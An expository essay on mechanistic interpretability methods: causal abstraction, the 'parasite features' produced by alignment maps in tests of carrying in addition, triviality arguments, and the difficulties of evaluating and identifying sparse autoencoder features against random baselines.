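Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a neural network implements a proposed algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if replacing matching internal values in both changes their outputs in the same way. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) compare the problem to studying the weather or an economy, where researchers group many small variables into a few large ones. They point out that we already know all the low-level causes of a neural network's output, but a list of multiplications does not help anyone understand it. The framework is meant to show when a simpler description is faithful to those causes.

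*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to addition. The algorithm it considered adds the final digits, adds the first digits, and sets a carry variable to 1 if the final digits sum to more than 9 and to 0 otherwise. For 27 + 64, the final digits sum to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. The carry for 18 + 11 is 0, because the final digits sum to only 9. Running the algorithm on 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11 makes the first digit 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, so the answer becomes 81.

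To do the same in the network, a researcher runs it on 18 + 11 and saves the part of its activations that is supposed to hold the carry. The researcher then runs it on 27 + 64, overwrites that part with the saved values, and lets the network finish. If it also answers 81, the two match on this pair of sums. In symbols, the algorithm computes a carry f(x) from the sum x, and then an answer g(x, f(x)). After the swap, the network should return

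g(27 + 64, f(18 + 11)) = 81,

and likewise for every other pair. If both sums have the same carry, the swap should leave the answer alone. This prevents a researcher from passing the test by copying too much, since overwriting everything the network knows about 27 + 64 would produce 29. In practice, the match is rarely perfect, so researchers report the percentage of pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer.

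### Finding where the carry might be

To run the test, a researcher must know which part of the activations to swap. At each layer, Llama 3.1 8B represents a word or number as 4,096 activations, and the carry could be spread over hundreds of them that also encode other things. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations to a new set of coordinates, one of which is supposed to be the carry. They convert the activations for both sums, copy that coordinate from one to the other, and convert the result back.

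In distributed alignment search, a program learns the map. It starts with a random map and performs a swap. The algorithm supplies the correct answer after the swap, here 81, and the program adjusts the map slightly to make the network more likely to give that answer. It repeats this for many pairs of sums without changing the network. Sutter and colleagues used 34,400 pairs for training and tested each map on 1,000 others.

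The original version of the method allows only rotations, which turn the axes of the space but do not stretch it. With a single coordinate for the carry, a rotation amounts to choosing one direction in the space of activations. This restriction reflects the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode each property along a direction or in a flat subspace. Rotations have worked in other cases. For example, Atticus Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They could not match the obvious algorithm to groups of individual units, but they could match it to the rotated activations.

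In 2025, Aaron Mueller and colleagues proposed the carried digit as a plausible variable for a benchmark of interpretability methods, but reported that no rotation they learned could align it with Llama. Sutter and colleagues therefore used a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations and then applies a linear stretch to two of the new coordinates, leaving the other 4,094 unchanged. With this map, the swaps worked on most of the held-out pairs, and worked best at the model's twentieth layer.

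The map's success in matching the carry is weak evidence that Llama has a carry variable that a rotation was too simple to find. Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to make swapping the carry change the answer by 1 instead of 10, then by 2, and so on up to 9, which no addition algorithm would do. Every version succeeded on at least 96.6 per cent of pairs, so the map could make the supposed carry worth 3 or 7 as easily as 10.

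### How a map can link unrelated directions

A small imaginary network shows how this can happen. One coordinate, D, is +1 for sums that need a carry and −1 for sums that do not, but nothing later in the network uses it. Another, S, is zero for every sum, but raising it by one unit would raise the answer by 5. The network gets its answers in some other way, which the swap does not affect.

When a researcher swaps one coordinate of a linear map, the activations h_base for the first sum change to

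h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w,

where h_source is the activations for the second sum. The direction r is where the map reads the difference between the two sums, and w is where it writes that difference. Suppose the map reads along D and writes equally along D and S, so that r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). For 27 + 64 and 18 + 11, the difference along D is −2. The swap therefore subtracts 2 from both coordinates.

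| State of the imaginary network | D | S | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64, undisturbed | 1 | 0 | 91 |
| 27 + 64 after the swap with 18 + 11 | −1 | −2 | 81 |
| 27 + 64 with both coordinates copied from 18 + 11 | −1 | 0 | 91 |

The network passes the test on this pair and would pass on every other pair. Swapping between two sums with the same carry changes nothing, and a swap that introduces a carry adds 10. But D has no effect on the answer and S does not respond to the sum, so the connection between them comes from the map. If the map wrote only 0.3 as much along S, a swap that introduces a carry would add 3 instead of 10.

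Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates inputs with an unrelated direction that moves outputs. The last row of the table exposes it in this network. If the two coordinates held the carry, copying both from 18 + 11 would have changed the answer to 81, but it did not. Copying only one coordinate works because it puts the network in a state that no sum produces.

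A rotation must read and write along the same direction. In the imaginary network, the best direction is halfway between D and S, which moves S by only 1 and changes the answer from 91 to 86. The answer could reach 81 if the two groups of sums were twice as far apart. Restricting researchers to rotations therefore makes parasites harder to find by accident, but does not rule them out.

Sutter and colleagues proved that a linear map can create such a feature whenever the activations meet four conditions. One direction must separate the two groups of inputs with a clear gap. Another must steer the output, so that pushing the activations past a threshold on one side produces one kind of output and pushing them past a threshold on the other side produces the opposite kind. The two directions must not lie along the same line. Finally, the groups must be compact enough that one amplification factor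 works for every swap. The factor must be large enough for the gap between groups to carry any activation past the threshold, but small enough that variation within a group does not.

For example, suppose the groups are at least 4 units apart and each spans at most 1 unit. Along the steering direction, normal activations lie between −1 and 1, and the thresholds are at −3 and 3. A swap between groups may have to move the activations by 4 units, from −1 to 3, so the factor must exceed 1. A swap within a group must move them by less than 2 units, the distance from 1 to 3, so the factor must be below 2. Any factor between 1 and 2 works, and none of these conditions requires the network to connect the two directions. The theorem for rotations is similar but needs a wider gap, since a rotation cannot amplify.

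### Gender and verbs

The clearest demonstrations use variables that nobody would expect a model to have. In English, the verb depends on the subject's number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", but not on its gender. Sutter and colleagues first imagine adding a unit to a language model. The unit is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and it has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. But an alignment map can link this unit to the direction that controls verbs, and swapping "woman" for "man" will then turn "is" into "are".

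A similar map works in a real model, Pythia 1B, without an extra unit. The model already distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects, which it must do to choose between "he" and "she". Another test, on Llama, linked the topic of a review to its sentiment. Swapping in the topic from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" made the model more likely to call "The concert was impressive and rewarding" negative. On average, such swaps made the requested label 37 times more likely relative to the other one. The words in the test sentences had not appeared in training, so success on new examples does not rule out a parasite.

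These results also make it doubtful that going back to rotations would avoid the problem. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations linked gender to verbs about as well as the richer maps did, shifting the odds roughly twelvefold at the best layer. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether these rotations were parasitic too, but they very likely were, because English verbs do not agree with the subject's gender.

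### Is the carry a parasite?

The argument is harder to make for the carry, since carrying and adding ten are related. Sutter and colleagues define a parasite as a link between directions that are causally independent in the model, but they have no general definition of independence. They offer two conditions, either of which they think is usually sufficient. Either the two directions concern unrelated properties of the data, like gender and verb number, or moving along one does not affect how the other works inside the model. Only the second condition could apply to the carry, so they had to look at what the activations do.

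They took the plane formed by the map's two stretched coordinates and moved activations to points all over it, using a randomly chosen sum for each point. Sums with and without a carry formed separate groups, but both lay in a region where moving an activation left the answer unchanged. The regions where it raised or lowered the answer by 10 lay along the opposite diagonal. As in the imaginary network, moving the activation for a sum that needs a carry to where sums without one naturally lie did not remove the carry from the answer.

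For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on whether the subject was singular or plural, which models do use to choose verbs. The activity for singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively. The natural activity was already where an intervention would have to put it, much as the fly's bump behaved normally after experimenters had moved it.

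They also removed the plane by deleting the part of the activations that lay in it. Llama's accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. When ten random planes were removed instead, accuracy averaged 99.12 per cent, with a spread of 0.13. The loss was slightly larger than for random planes, but far smaller than we would expect if the model stored the carry only in that plane. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so a model that had stopped carrying would get close to half of its sums wrong.

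However, networks can compensate for a missing part. Sutter and colleagues cite two studies in which later components of a language model partly made up for one that researchers had removed, and they accept that a small loss does not prove the plane is unused. The same difficulty applies to the mice that kept their plans after experimenters silenced one side of a frontal area. Compensation would be a less likely explanation if a check showed that other parts of Llama do not change what they contribute when the plane is missing.

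Together, the plane, the removal and the maps worth 1 to 9 make it likely that this particular match is a parasite. Llama might still encode a carry, either in a curved arrangement that no linear map can isolate or in several places at once. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them in a way that resembles turning the hands of a clock. In that scheme, going past ten brings the hand back round, so there may be no separate carry to find.

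### Interpretability illusions

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had already described a related failure, which they called an interpretability illusion. In a simple example, a network with three internal units returns whatever number it receives. The first and third units copy the input, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. An input of 3 gives units (3, 0, 3) and an output of 3, and an input of 7 gives units (7, 0, 7) and an output of 7.

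If a researcher swaps the direction halfway between the first two units, the swap adds 2 to each, because the inputs differ by 4 in the first unit and by nothing in the second. The units become (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The swap makes it look as though the first two units carry the input to the output, although only the third unit does. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it affects the output but is never active on normal inputs. Because this swap uses a single direction, a rotation can find it.

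Makelov and colleagues objected that such an intervention relies on the network's null space, the changes in activation that don't affect the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this is not a fault in itself. For example, a network might store a quantity by making two units rise and fall together, while the next layer uses only the second. The natural direction for this quantity lies halfway between the units, so half of any proper swap has no effect on the output. It would be odd to call the swap an illusion, because it changes the units just as a new input would.

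Wu and colleagues seem right that researchers cannot identify an illusion by checking whether an intervention involves the null space. But their reply does not help with the second unit in the three-unit network, which no normal input activates. Parasite features are a broader problem than either side considered, because the direction that separates the inputs can be one the network uses for another task, as with gender and pronouns, and the steering direction can be active on some inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat Makelov's illusions as a special case of parasites, and object to the false link rather than to the use of idle directions.

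### Can a rock run a program?

Philosophers worried about overly permissive maps long before anyone studied language models. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, on a simple view of what it takes to run a program, almost any object runs almost any program. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. Suppose also that a rock passes through four slightly different physical states in four hours. If we define A as "the rock's first or third state" and B as "its second or fourth state", the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that, on such a view, the wall behind him was running a word processor.

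David Chalmers answered that the map has to match the system's causal structure. A system that runs a program must also do what the program would have done from other starting points, and we can't learn that from the rock's four states. He also required separate parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the system, with the same dependencies between them. His account excludes the rock, and it sounds much like causal abstraction, in which researchers change one variable, leave the rest alone, and check what happens.

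But a stronger triviality argument survives these requirements. An earlier paper with some of the same authors as the work on parasites, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task matches any neural network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
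- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order of layers, to fit the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the result holds. If the activations for 27 + 64 differ from those for every other sum, a complicated enough map can identify the sum from them and compute the carry itself. When the researcher swaps in a different carry, the map can produce activations that make the network output 81, even though the network has never computed a carry. All five assumptions are at least roughly plausible for language models, although whether real models can produce every output is debatable.

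Such maps can sometimes be learned in practice. Using a reversible network with several layers as the alignment map, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm perfectly to small Pythia models on a task that asks who receives an object in a story. The maps succeeded even with models too small to do the task, and with models whose connections were still random. On another task, however, none of their maps did better than about 50 per cent for one of the algorithms, even though the theorem applied to it.

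They also followed a model with 410 million connection strengths as it learned the task about stories. The most complicated map gave a nearly perfect match from the start, about 3,000 training steps before the model began to do the task well. Simpler maps succeeded only later, and a linear map came close only when training had finished. The simplicity of the map that works is therefore some evidence about what the network has learned, but it is not decisive. For the carry, stretching two coordinates was enough to produce a false match.

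### Accepting that the network implements the algorithm

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept most of the triviality result. In their view, a network implements an algorithm whenever some map lets researchers control the network in the way the algorithm predicts, and even a strange map can give real control. But they think some true claims of this kind explain nothing.

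They illustrate this with the task of judging whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the results. A different circuit could compute whether the first pair matches, but separately compute the final answer from all four objects at once, without ever computing whether the second pair matches. A researcher can still define that missing variable as "whether the circuit's first result agrees with its final answer", and this definition is always correct. Changing the variable requires rewriting part of the circuit, but the changes have all the effects they would have in the obvious algorithm. On their account, this circuit therefore implements the obvious algorithm.

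Geiger and colleagues know many people will find this hard to accept, and suggest the objection is really about explanation. Researchers usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, and a map that fits badly with how the system works is unlikely to help. For example, a child who really compares two pairs of faces should also be able to compare two pairs of arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one that gave prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

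This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but it leaves the word "implements" with little meaning. On their account, Llama implements the carrying algorithm. It also implements an algorithm that finds the right sum and then adds three times the difference between the carry and its proper value. This correction is zero unless someone interferes. The maps worth 1 to 9 provide the necessary control over the model. Most people who ask whether Llama carries the one want to know which of these algorithms it uses.

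Testing sufficiently different inputs is a better way to find out. A carry variable found in sums like "The sum of 27 and 64 is" should also work for 127 + 264 and for numbers written as words. A parasite might pass these tests too, because the direction that separates the sums and the direction that moves the answers could both still work in the new format. But if the swap failed on new inputs that the model still added correctly, the supposed variable could not be what the model generally relies on.

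### Several algorithms for one network

Even without parasites, the evidence may fit more than one algorithm. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025 with networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Several algorithms passed the swap test on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it. The explanation was therefore not identifiable, as with the fibre connections in tractography.

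Adding two numbers produces a carry in the ones column exactly when the last digit of the answer is smaller than the last digit of the first number. In 27 + 64, the answer ends in 1, which is less than 7, so there is a carry. One algorithm could set the carry by checking whether 7 + 4 exceeds 9. Another could find the last digit of the answer first and then compare it with 7. Both algorithms have the same carry for every sum, so swapping the carry cannot distinguish them.

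Researchers can distinguish two algorithms for addition by swapping the last digit of the answer. The first algorithm works out the carry directly from the digits being added. The second works out the last digit of the answer, then carries a 1 if that digit is smaller than the last digit of the first number. Suppose a researcher takes the 9 from the answer to 18 + 11 and uses it as the last digit of the answer to 27 + 64. The first algorithm has already set the carry to 1, so it returns 99. The second compares 9 with 7, finds no carry and returns 89. Whether researchers can tell the algorithms apart therefore depends on which interventions they try.

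Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this point with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. *Position* argues that researchers should say which explanations their experiments cannot distinguish, and limit their claims accordingly. By this standard, a successful swap in Llama shows that a particular intervention changes the first digit of the answer on the sums tested, but not that the model computes its answers with a carry.

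Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since any explanation that works may be enough for a researcher who wants to predict or control a network. That is fair for some purposes, but the algorithms here predict different answers, 99 and 89, so even a researcher who cares only about control has a reason to find out which algorithm is right.

### Networks built to run a known program

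Nobody knows how Llama adds, so researchers can't check the swap test's results there against a known answer. They have therefore built networks whose workings they know in advance. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Tracr, which compiles a program into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A researcher writes the program in RASP, a language whose operations resemble those of a transformer, and Tracr calculates connection strengths that carry it out. Each of the program's variables gets its own coordinates in the activations, so the researcher knows where every variable is without searching.

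Researchers can use such a network to show that a method makes mistakes. If alignment search cannot find a variable that the program contains, the search has missed something real. A researcher could also write an addition program that combines an estimate with the last digit, without using a carry, then compile it and search the network for a carry. If a map passed the test anyway, that result would not show how the network reached its answers. Geiger and colleagues could still say that the network implements both algorithms, but the researcher would know which one it was compiled from.

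Passing a test on a compiled network is weaker evidence for a method, because the result may not transfer to trained networks. Simulated brain scans have the same limitation. Tracr's compiled networks have mostly zero connections and keep their variables separate. Trained networks pack many properties into overlapping directions, which gives an alignment map far more opportunities to combine a direction that separates inputs with one that moves outputs. A method could therefore avoid these spurious combinations on a compiled network and still produce them in Llama.

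Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues introduced InterpBench, a collection of trained networks, in 2024 to close part of this gap. They trained the networks in the ordinary way but added a penalty whenever swapping a chosen component did not have the effect expected from a known program. They added a second penalty for effects on the output from components outside the program. The resulting connections look more like those of ordinary trained networks.

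The known answers for these networks come partly from swaps, the kind of test in question. This is less circular than it sounds, because Gupta and colleagues chose the component for each variable in advance and trained the network to fit, whereas alignment search takes a finished network and looks for any direction that fits. A parasite can arise only if the map can join two directions after training. But the networks are small, and a network trained to follow a chosen program may be tidier than one that learns its own.

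The benchmark in which Mueller and colleagues proposed the carry variable uses both approaches. For an InterpBench network, it scores methods by how well they recover the known connections. For the carry in Llama, it has to score them by how often their swaps succeed, and the parasitic map scores higher on that measure than any rotation.

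## Features that sparse autoencoders find in language models

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers can look for features in a language model without first choosing a specific one, as they must when they search a network for a carried digit. They train the SAE on the model's activations to produce a dictionary of thousands or millions of directions, each of which may stand for some property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Someone then reads the passages in which a direction is most active and gives it a label. These labels are often convincing, but dictionaries with random parts can get labels that are nearly as good, so a convincing label is weak evidence that the model uses the property.

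### More features than dimensions

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, would explain this. A layer has one dimension for each activation, so a layer with 2,304 activations has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others. This does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

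*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share a single number. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the network stores the first minus the second. A stored value of 1 means only the first feature is present, and −1 means only the second is. A value of 0 usually means neither is present, but it also occurs when both are. A decoder that separates positive from negative values therefore goes wrong only when both features are present, which happens once in 10,000 inputs if p is 1 per cent. The best linear decoder, which can only rescale and shift the stored number, explains only half of the variance in each feature, however rare the features are. A poor result from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has not stored something.

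A neuron can respond to several features even without superposition. For example, two features can lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, but rotating the axes separates them completely.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is common, each activation vector x should be roughly a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions by approximating x as

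x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

The directions d₁ to dₘ form the dictionary, and b is a fixed offset. The strengths z₁ to zₘ are never negative, and most are zero for any given input. An encoder computes the strengths from x, and a decoder multiplies each strength by its direction and adds up the results. A latent is one item in the dictionary, with its direction and strength. A dictionary usually has many times more directions than x has dimensions.

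In the standard version, training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

as small as possible. The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, the sum of the strengths penalises using many latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, BatchTopK shares out a total among a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders learn dictionaries of several sizes, one inside another.

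This objective does not refer to the features that the network uses. For example, suppose a network stores "red" and "square" along perpendicular directions, each always with a strength of 1. Of 100 descriptions, 80 mention a red square, 10 mention something else that is red, and 10 mention a square of another colour.

| Latents in the dictionary | Latents active over 100 descriptions | Sum of strengths | Reconstruction error |
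|---|---|---|---|
| "red" and "square" | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| "red", "square" and "red square" | 100 | 133 | 0 |

The "red square" latent points halfway between the other two, so one activation of strength √2, or about 1.41, can replace two of strength 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct every description perfectly, but training favours the one with the extra latent. The "red" latent is then inactive for 80 of the 90 red things, although its label may look right to anyone who reads only the passages that activate it. A related failure, which researchers call absorption, occurs in real dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns for this reason against treating an inactive latent as a sign that the information is absent.

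"Red square" is a real pattern in these descriptions by Dennett's test, because it lets us describe them more briefly, but the network in the example has no part that corresponds to it. An efficient description of the activations, like the one the autoencoder found, does not always identify the parts that produced them.

### Recovery when the features are known

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how often autoencoders find the true features in artificial activations. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so its settings matched the way they had made the data. They then compared each true feature with the most similar latent, using cosine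 similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

| Design | Features recovered when all were equally common | Features recovered when some were much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When the features were equally common, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. A wrong dictionary can approximate most activations because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions can be combined in so many ways. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because its strict limit on the number of active latents per input allowed fewer alternative solutions.

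In the other test, the most common features occurred in about 1 activation vector in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but they recovered almost only the most common features. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activations. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features. This matters if researchers hope to find a rare feature, such as one for deception.

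These features were independent of one another, but those of a language model probably are not. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder, and the red squares support this claim. The team also tried a benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three designs, although all four explained at least 77 per cent of the variance.

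TopK's success also depends on choosing the right number of active latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic test, with 128 features, in which TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of them with 20 active latents but only 23.4 per cent with 50. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, or whether a single number would suit every input.

### Dictionaries with random parts

With a real language model there are no known features to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues used a null test. They trained ordinary autoencoders on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 73,728 latents each. They also trained three kinds of autoencoder in which chance fixed an important part:

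- One kept the dictionary's directions at random values, so that only the encoder and the offsets could learn.
- Another let the directions move, but each had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A third kept the encoder's directions random, so that chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent.

If high scores depend on learning meaningful latents, the ordinary autoencoders should have done much better than these.

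The interpretability score tests whether a description predicts when a latent is active. One language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate the latent and writes a description. Another is given 100 passages, half of which activate the latent, and uses the description to guess which ones do. Probing tests whether a classifier can recognise a property, such as the topic of a news story, from the single latent that best separates examples with and without the property.

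The editing test uses facts about cities. Researchers copy some of the latents for "Tokyo" into the model's activations for "Paris". If the edit succeeds, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

In the main comparison, dictionaries with random parts scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The fuller results for BatchTopK show that the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different kinds of random dictionary.

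| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than the random dictionaries in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of the 30 and at editing in 20. Each kind had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence that two kinds are equally good. It is therefore too strong to say that the random dictionaries match the trained ones overall, although many of the gaps are surprisingly small.

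Some of the close scores between trained and random autoencoders are weaker evidence against the trained ones than they seem. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would leave every other fact alone. In the deeper layer of Gemma, the trained autoencoders scored 0.51 and the random ones between 0.49 and 0.51, so none of them could edit much. The dictionary with fully random directions in the table is also only slightly better than making no edit.

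The directions in the dictionary that matched the trained one at editing were less random than they sound. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A direction that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any chosen feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of reaching 0.8 with a given feature, but 0.6 is still far above chance, and the latent's encoder can learn freely. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.3, and under it the probing and editing scores fell to 0.64 and 0.68. The scores are therefore less sensitive to the directions than one would hope, but the test does not show that learning has no effect on them.

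The random encoder is a stricter test of interpretability, because a description concerns when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained latents averaged 0.90. Surprisingly, some still scored that high, including one for words about kindness and other good qualities.

### Unreal features or uninformative scores

These results could mean that the latents do not correspond to real features, or only that such scores cannot show whether they do. Korznikov and colleagues claim only the second, and describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a judgement on sparse autoencoders. If 90 per cent of real features and 80 per cent of spurious latents would pass a test, passing it raises the probability that a latent is real only from 50 per cent to 53 per cent.

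Korznikov and colleagues found that, on real activations, TopK dictionaries with random parts scored nearly as well as trained ones. They infer that TopK succeeded on synthetic data because the setting was simplified. But they seem to overlook that if these scores can't show that an autoencoder has recovered the true features, they can't show that it has failed to do so either.

A defender of sparse autoencoders might say that latents are meaningful in groups and should not be judged one at a time. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by probing with the five best latents, and found that the best random dictionaries were only 3 to 8 per cent behind the trained ones. They consider this evidence against the group view as well, and object that researchers usually label and change latents one at a time, which makes little sense if only groups have meaning. The table gives the group view some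 support, however. With five latents, the trained dictionary's lead over the two least successful random ones grows to more than 0.1, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5.

Another reply is that a dictionary can be useful whether or not its entries are the model's own parts. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat usefulness as a separate question, but the results there are mixed too. In one comparison of ways to make a model answer in a chosen language, a direction computed as the difference between the average activations for two sets of text scored 84.5, while a direction from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of this research after negative results on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders have a better case as tools for exploration, because a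 difference of averages can find only a property that someone has already thought of.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond. The researchers had tested many small blocks of the image without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 8,000 blocks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, about eight will seem to respond by chance, whether the animal is dead or alive.

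In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They replaced every connection strength in BERT, an older language model, with a random number and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. They chose an easy case, in which correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations. In harder cases, a result is well above chance but no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

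The comparison with the salmon is inexact because a random network responds to its input, while the salmon's brain did not respond to the photographs at all. "Wonderful" and "terrible" still produce different activations in a random network, so a probe can correctly detect sentiment in them, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models that had never been trained themselves, and found latents that seemed interpretable. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that average scores for trained and untrained models were similar in several settings. Part of the explanation is that text is itself sparse, because most words are absent from most passages, and random layers can preserve much of this structure. If a latent in an untrained model is active only for "Paris", that label is accurate,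 but it describes the text and is not evidence of what a model learns.

In their null tests, Korznikov and colleagues put random parts in the dictionary to check whether a score depends on what the autoencoder has learned, while Heap and colleagues used a random language model to check whether it depends on what the language model has learned. Researchers who claim that a model has learned a feature need at least the comparison with an untrained model. Méloux and colleagues also suggest comparing the trained model with partly trained ones, or with models in which only some layers are random, which could show when and where a structure appears.

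### When training runs disagree

Correcting for chance does not help if several explanations fit the activations equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider this lack of identifiability the deeper problem. A simple test for it is to train two autoencoders on the same activations with different random starting values. When Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose did this for Llama 3 8B in 2025, using autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each, only about 30 per cent of the latents appeared in both. They concluded that an autoencoder's dictionary of latents is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

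Low overlap does not prove that the other latents are spurious. If a model had a million features and each dictionary contained a random 131,000 of them, every latent would be real, but two dictionaries would share only about 13 per cent of their latents. Training favours common features, though, so two good dictionaries should overlap more than random samples would. Agreement between runs does not prove that a latent is real either, because the runs use the same data and objective. Any number of runs might find the "red square" latent, for the same reason that microscopists kept finding mesosomes in chemically fixed cells.

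Two runs can also learn different latents that span the same space. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a circle in a plane, and each autoencoder covers the circle with four latents at right angles to their neighbours. If one set is rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other, the closest latents in the two sets have a cosine similarity of 0.71, though both sets span the same plane. A comparison of individual latents would count this as a failure, even though both autoencoders have found the right structure.

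*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes autoencoders trained on synthetic data containing doughnuts, spheres and other shapes. An autoencoder covered a shape either with many latents that each marked one spot or with a few that served as coordinates for the whole shape, depending on how many latents it used for each activation. In language models, the latents fell between these two cases. For example, one latent was active for cold weather and another for extreme heat, and they covered different parts of a curve that represented temperature. Goodfire then grouped latents that tended to be active in related patterns and found curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B. This evidence would be stronger if the same analysis of an untrained model did not produce similar curves.

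If subspaces recur across runs but single latents do not, it is better to treat the subspace as the discovered structure and the latents as one choice of coordinates for it. Researchers would still need a suitable baseline, because the directions in which activations vary most are a property of the data, and almost any method will find them repeatedly, whether or not the model uses them as a unit.

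### The strong feature hypothesis

Many researchers hoped that a sufficiently large dictionary would describe everything a network does. That hope depends on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that all of a network's computation consists of operations on features, and that each feature has its own direction and a meaning people can understand in isolation. If it were true, researchers could in principle check a model for dangerous behaviour by reading through its features. There is much better support for the weaker claim that networks represent some properties, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, along directions.

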